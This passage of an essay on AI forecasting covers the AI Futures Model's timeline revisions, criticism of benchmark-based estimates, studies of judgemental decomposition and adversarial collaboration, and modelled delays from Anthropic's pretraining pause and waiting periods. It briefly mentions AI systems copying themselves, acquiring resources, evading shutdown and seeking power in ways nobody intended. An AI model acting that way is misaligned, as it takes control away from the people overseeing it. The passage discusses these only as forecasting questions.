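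The real model behaved the same way. With the November observation alone, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Adding a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the median later, because most of the simulations consistent with the November observation had grown faster than that figure allows.

Keeping only the simulations that match the observed speed-up cannot correct for a cause the model leaves out. Of 10,000 simulations that use Kokotajlo's August distributions, fewer than 400 reach that speed-up, and those combine parameter values that he had thought unlikely together. If the true cause is an omitted one, such as a one-time improvement in training data, this filter will still pick simulations in which AI's help grows steeply, because only those reach the speed-up.

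Filtering also treats the measurement as certain. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 70% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Someone who had given a speed-up that large a 4% probability should then raise it to 16%, but filtering in effect raises it to 100%. The forecasters had reasons to distrust their old 4%, but the February date is too early for anyone who seriously doubts METR's estimate.

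### Simpler extrapolations

The forecasters did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November observation only | February 2027 |
| Research taste continues at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift rises by a growing factor with each index point | July or December 2027 |
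| Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if a software explosion happens |
| Employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the research-taste method partly because it includes further automation and usually starts from better taste, about that of a median researcher in September 2026. The method that uses uplift per index point gives December if employees' reports are accurate. It gives July if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, because the whole speed-up would then have happened within twelve months. This is again the effect of the May data point.

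Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that software progress alone can keep accelerating, which is the point in dispute. Several of the other methods use figures from Anthropic, whose employees may overstate how much AI helps them. The narrow spread of dates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the six methods were independent.

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, made her own calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). She notes that better software is only one source of progress, so if training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires software progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure applies if software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, and the higher if it supplies half. She then widens the range to 2 to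 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to software progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and only labour increases, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes the square of that gain in labour, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely, and had said in advance that one would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

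Extra computing power for experiments would weaken this chain considerably. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour with the usual growth in experiments, but only about 3 times the labour if experiments also get twice the usual computing power.

Cotra's main conclusion is that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She reasons that better AI speeds up researchers, who then produce still better AI sooner. The measured doubling supports the claim that better AI speeds up researchers, but it does not show that each further round will be as productive, which depends on how quickly research gets harder.

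After weighing all the methods, all the forecasters in the November update thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

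### Reasons for doubt

A new technique can accelerate AI progress without a feedback loop in which AI does the research. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer).

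The estimate also depends on which AI models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Recent internal models, which few outsiders can test, make that explanation much less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He compared time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that benchmark scores imply were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

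A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 23 months at a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set a very long required horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the forecasts already account for part of that gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is harder to reconcile with the forecasts, because a longer required horizon allows for a fixed gap but not a growing one. However, the finding covers only four months at one company.

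Even people who accept METR's finding disagree about what it implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and points out that small changes in an accelerating trend can change the predicted date a lot.

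METR's work on public models also shows a limit of this kind of testing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains in abilities that matter for AI research, but adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same problem with its benchmarks, because its models score close to the maximum on more and more of them.

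### How other forecasters did

Like the AI Futures Model, many other forecasts underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

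| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
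| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

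Todd attributes many of his errors to how often he forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, but it did. Cotra similarly underestimated algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors because she expected it to be slower than her best data suggested.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, with actual progress at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. However, the scenario showed the path its writers thought most likely, and their median forecasts were later. Unusually fast AI progress over an 18-month period also favours anyone who guesses high. High guesses had no such advantage for GDP and employment, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effect by now.

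## Whether models help people who disagree

A model that predicts the wrong dates may still have improved its users' judgement or helped them find where they disagree. Hardly anyone has tested whether models of an intelligence explosion do this. There is better evidence about the general practice they rely on, splitting a hard question into easier ones.

### When splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists call the practice judgemental decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested it with 280 people and ten quantities whose true values they took from almanacs. Some people guessed each quantity directly. Others estimated several parts that the experimenters had chosen, and multiplying the parts gave the answer. An error factor of 10 means that the answer was ten times too high or too low:

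| Quantity | True value | Error factor, direct guess | Error factor, split estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

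Splitting estimates into parts helped with five of the six large numbers but hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the gains for the large numbers but not the losses for the small ones. They reasoned that people have little feel for very large numbers and tend to replace them with something that sounds more reasonable. As an example, they cite a typing error in a 1975 paper on decomposition, which Armstrong co-wrote. The paper gave the number of cards people sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and researchers repeated the figure in later papers without questioning it.

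Splitting an estimate into parts works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives an answer that is 44% too high. In the Argentine immigrants example, people were as unsure about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts only added to the error.

In the experiment, splitting reduced disagreement on some questions and increased it on others. For the area of the US, the upper quartile of direct guesses was 200 times the lower one, and splitting cut that ratio to about 2. For the immigrants, it raised the ratio from 10 to almost 140. The car accidents show that a method can improve a group's judgement while increasing its disagreement. The ratio rose from 15 to more than 50, but the answers became far more accurate on average. People who guessed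 directly had mostly agreed on numbers that were much too small.

AI forecasts resemble both the large-number and the small-number questions in the experiment. People have no intuition for the 10^31 to 10^38 operations in Bio Anchors, which a model handles easily. But the final answer is usually a few years or decades, which people can guess directly. A tenfold error in the training requirement moves that answer by only about a year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. An error in the growth rate matters more, as it did in Bio Anchors. So decomposition should help most where someone has measured the growth rates, and least where the parts are as uncertain as the date itself, as with the seven gaps between a saturated benchmark and a superhuman coder. Forecasters also choose how to split the problem, whereas people in the experiment were given the parts.

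### An organised search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI tried to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project. An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents carry out together. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The project concerned the risk of catastrophe, not the speed of an intelligence explosion, and participants exchanged arguments and probabilities rather than equations.

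The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their views the most. One of the best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

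Questions whose answers would be expected to bring people closer together are hard to find, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned person would put the risk at 30% if the answer to a question were yes and 10% if it were no, while a sceptic would put it at 1% and 0.1%. A yes would widen the gap between them to 29 points, and a no would narrow it to about 10. If both think the two answers are equally likely, the expected gap is 19.5 points, the same as today's. If the sceptic instead gives a yes only a 10% chance, he or she expects the gap to shrink to about 12 points on average. People who expect the same events over the next few years therefore have no reason to think those events will bring them closer together, however much each event would change their estimates.

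The Forecasting Research Institute traced more of the disagreement to expectations about the long term and to general outlook, such as how quickly the world usually changes. The journal version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, has a subtitle that refers to exploring the limits of the method. The groups disagreed less about risk over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. The median estimates of the chance of severe harm over that period, including large falls in population as well as extinction, were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Part of the dispute was therefore about timing, which models of timelines and takeoff do address.

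Past accuracy does not show which side to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in an earlier tournament, in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those questions covered several kinds of risk, so the result is compatible with Todd's finding that superforecasters were further behind on AI.

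### Mapping a disagreement in software

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project mapped the arguments about AI risk as connected claims and later turned part of the map into a calculation. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a program based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report divides the route to catastrophe into steps, such as people being able to build AIs with advanced planning abilities, some of those AIs seeking power in ways nobody intended, and humans failing to stop them. Users set six probabilities with sliders, and the program multiplies them.

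The example settings give a 0.37% chance of catastrophe, while the median among specialists who reviewed Carlsmith's report is 9.15%. Answers averaging 39% and 67% across the questions are enough to produce this 25-fold difference. Two people this far apart could therefore find that they differ moderately on every question rather than sharply on any one.

The program is better at displaying disagreement than at reducing it. The reviewers' answers vary so much that the project fitted a probability distribution to them, in which about 10% of experts put the risk above 17% and 5% put it above 27%. A few results are blank because reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question, and anyone who rejects it has no inputs to compare with the others'.

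Other people find no particular flaw in such an argument but still distrust it, because long abstract arguments often go wrong in unexpected ways. The program lets them choose how much weight to give the detailed argument relative to broader considerations. This at least puts a number on a vague objection, but the number is another guess, and two users who choose different weights have no obvious way to settle which is better.

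MTAIR's advocates cite a decades-long deadlock between oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a decision model moved the discussion to specific assumptions, aims and options, and 20 of 22 organisations then backed the same plan, which the state legislature made law almost unanimously. This is the advocates' own account, and it does not show how much of the agreement was due to the model rather than to years of negotiation.

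The case also suited a model better than the dispute about AI does. The platforms existed, the options for them were limited, and engineers and biologists could estimate the cost and effects of each option. Much of the conflict was over what the parties wanted, and people who want different things can accept the same plan for different reasons. They can't bargain in the same way over whether *r* is above 1. The precedent is more relevant to narrower questions, such as which of several policies would slow AI research the most, because the options are known and people may agree on one without agreeing on a date.

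### Objections to models, and replies

Critics often complain that a model turns guesses into exact-looking dates. The physicist titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone based life decisions on it, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland gave the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away. Even "extreme uncertainty" has to be quantified, because an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years calls for different plans from a substantial chance in the next five.

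Lifland is right that people cannot avoid having some forecast, but a model does not always improve it. Direct guesses were closer to the correct answer in four of MacGregor and Armstrong's ten problems. People can also extend a measured trend instead of relying on intuition or an elaborate model, and this requires fewer guesses than an elaborate model does.

Explicit numbers make some disagreements easier to find. Kokotajlo once disagreed strongly with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. When he read the details, he found an estimate that transformative AI would need 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power to run than GPT-4. He challenged that number, and by his account the exchange was productive. If the forecast had been written only in prose, the two might have argued about whether AI was overhyped.

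Modellers can also choose equations that suit their existing beliefs, as one commenter suspected had happened with Bio Anchors. They have plenty of room to do this, since structural changes alone have moved forecasts by years. At least one modeller, though, has changed his mind because of his own model. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was still that the full automation of coding was no more than five years away. He decided that this intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, mostly following the model. The change may not have been an improvement, because his forecasts became earlier again in 2026.

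Publishing a model's code helps only if somebody can read it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that ordinary code is not transparent, because experts on a subject may not be programmers. The AI 2027 timelines code was only about 300 lines long, but it took a computational physicist to find some of its faults. MTAIR's developers built their program in visual software to make it easier to follow, but it has about 150 components, so checking it may still be slow.

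Far more people see a model's graphs than its equations. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and titotal wrote the critique partly because the story and its technical-looking charts were spreading so widely. One of those charts did not come from the model. The AI Futures Project defends publication as a way to show why its members thought 2027 was plausible. It compares the scenario to a war game about Taiwan, which military planners learn from without expecting it to predict the course of a war. The comparison fits the story better than it fits the probability distributions, which are forecasts.

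### Adjusting the output by hand

Because every model leaves things out, some forecasters publish a personal adjustment beside the model's output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model gave late 2030 as the median date for an Automated Coder with Lifland's parameters. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. But he adjusted takeoff to be faster, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

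The adjustment lets readers separate calculation from judgement, but it also brings back the unaided judgement that a model is supposed to constrain. Readers can check an allowance for unknown mistakes only afterwards. Lifland had made a similar allowance for the AI 2027 model and was glad of it by December 2025, when the later date looked more accurate. The newer adjustment looks worse so far, because by November 2026 he thought even a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

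Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the parameters. He trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines because few people had studied takeoff. Earlier revisions support his view that modelling choices matter more, since most of the three- to five-year change between the April and December models came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research.

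The remark fits 2026 less well. In August, the forecasters' dispute about research taste was reduced to a disagreement over two parameters. In November, they changed their forecasts sharply in response to METR's finding, although nobody had settled how to model takeoff. When there are few measurements, arguing about the structure of models may be the only way to make progress, but a single good measurement can matter more than a year of such argument.

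### What a six-week delay changes

A decision in late 2026 shows what a formal model can add when the options are known. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

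Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimate assumes that research continues during the delay.

Simple arithmetic shows how the delay could be so short. If research runs at 94% of the pace it would have had with the new model, the company loses 6% of 42 days' work, or 2.5 days. If the new model would instead have doubled the pace, the company would lose three weeks. This calculation is much cruder than the simulation, but it shows that someone who doubts the answer could ask how much the new model would have helped.

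Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to develop further ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effects, as did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the same takeoff model:

| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
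| 14-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Waiting before each new AI model joins the research can delay superintelligence by more than the length of one wait, because the wait is repeated with every generation. Suppose the first generation takes eight months of research, every generation takes the same amount of work, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the first five generations are ready in months 8, 12, 14, 15 and 15.5. With a two-month wait for each model, they are ready in months 8, 13, 16, 18 and 19, so the fifth arrives three and a half months later. This is less than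 the eight months that the four waits add up to, because research continues with the previous model during each wait.

The ranking of these policies is more trustworthy than the estimated number of days each would delay AI. Under many assumptions, including quite different dates for an Automated Coder, a repeated wait should delay AI more than a single postponement of similar length. The exact delays depend on how much each new AI speeds up research, and the model had just failed a test on this point. They also depend on how companies would apply the rule. Lifland assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and called this generous. Because both analyses use the same model, their agreement is not independent evidence for the ranking or the delays.

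A model can also show that two options are so close that the choice between them should depend on something else. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compared waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may use for research into more capable AI. The cap seemed about as good or slightly better, though they warned that this judgement could easily change. Because the difference was small, they recommended pushing for whichever policy was much more feasible politically.

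Amodei's stated reason for Anthropic's delay was to improve security and alignment before training. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if, as the figure of 2 to 3 days suggests, dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. The takeoff model cannot settle how much time is enough, because its equations describe how fast AI improves and do not cover how fast people learn to make it safe.
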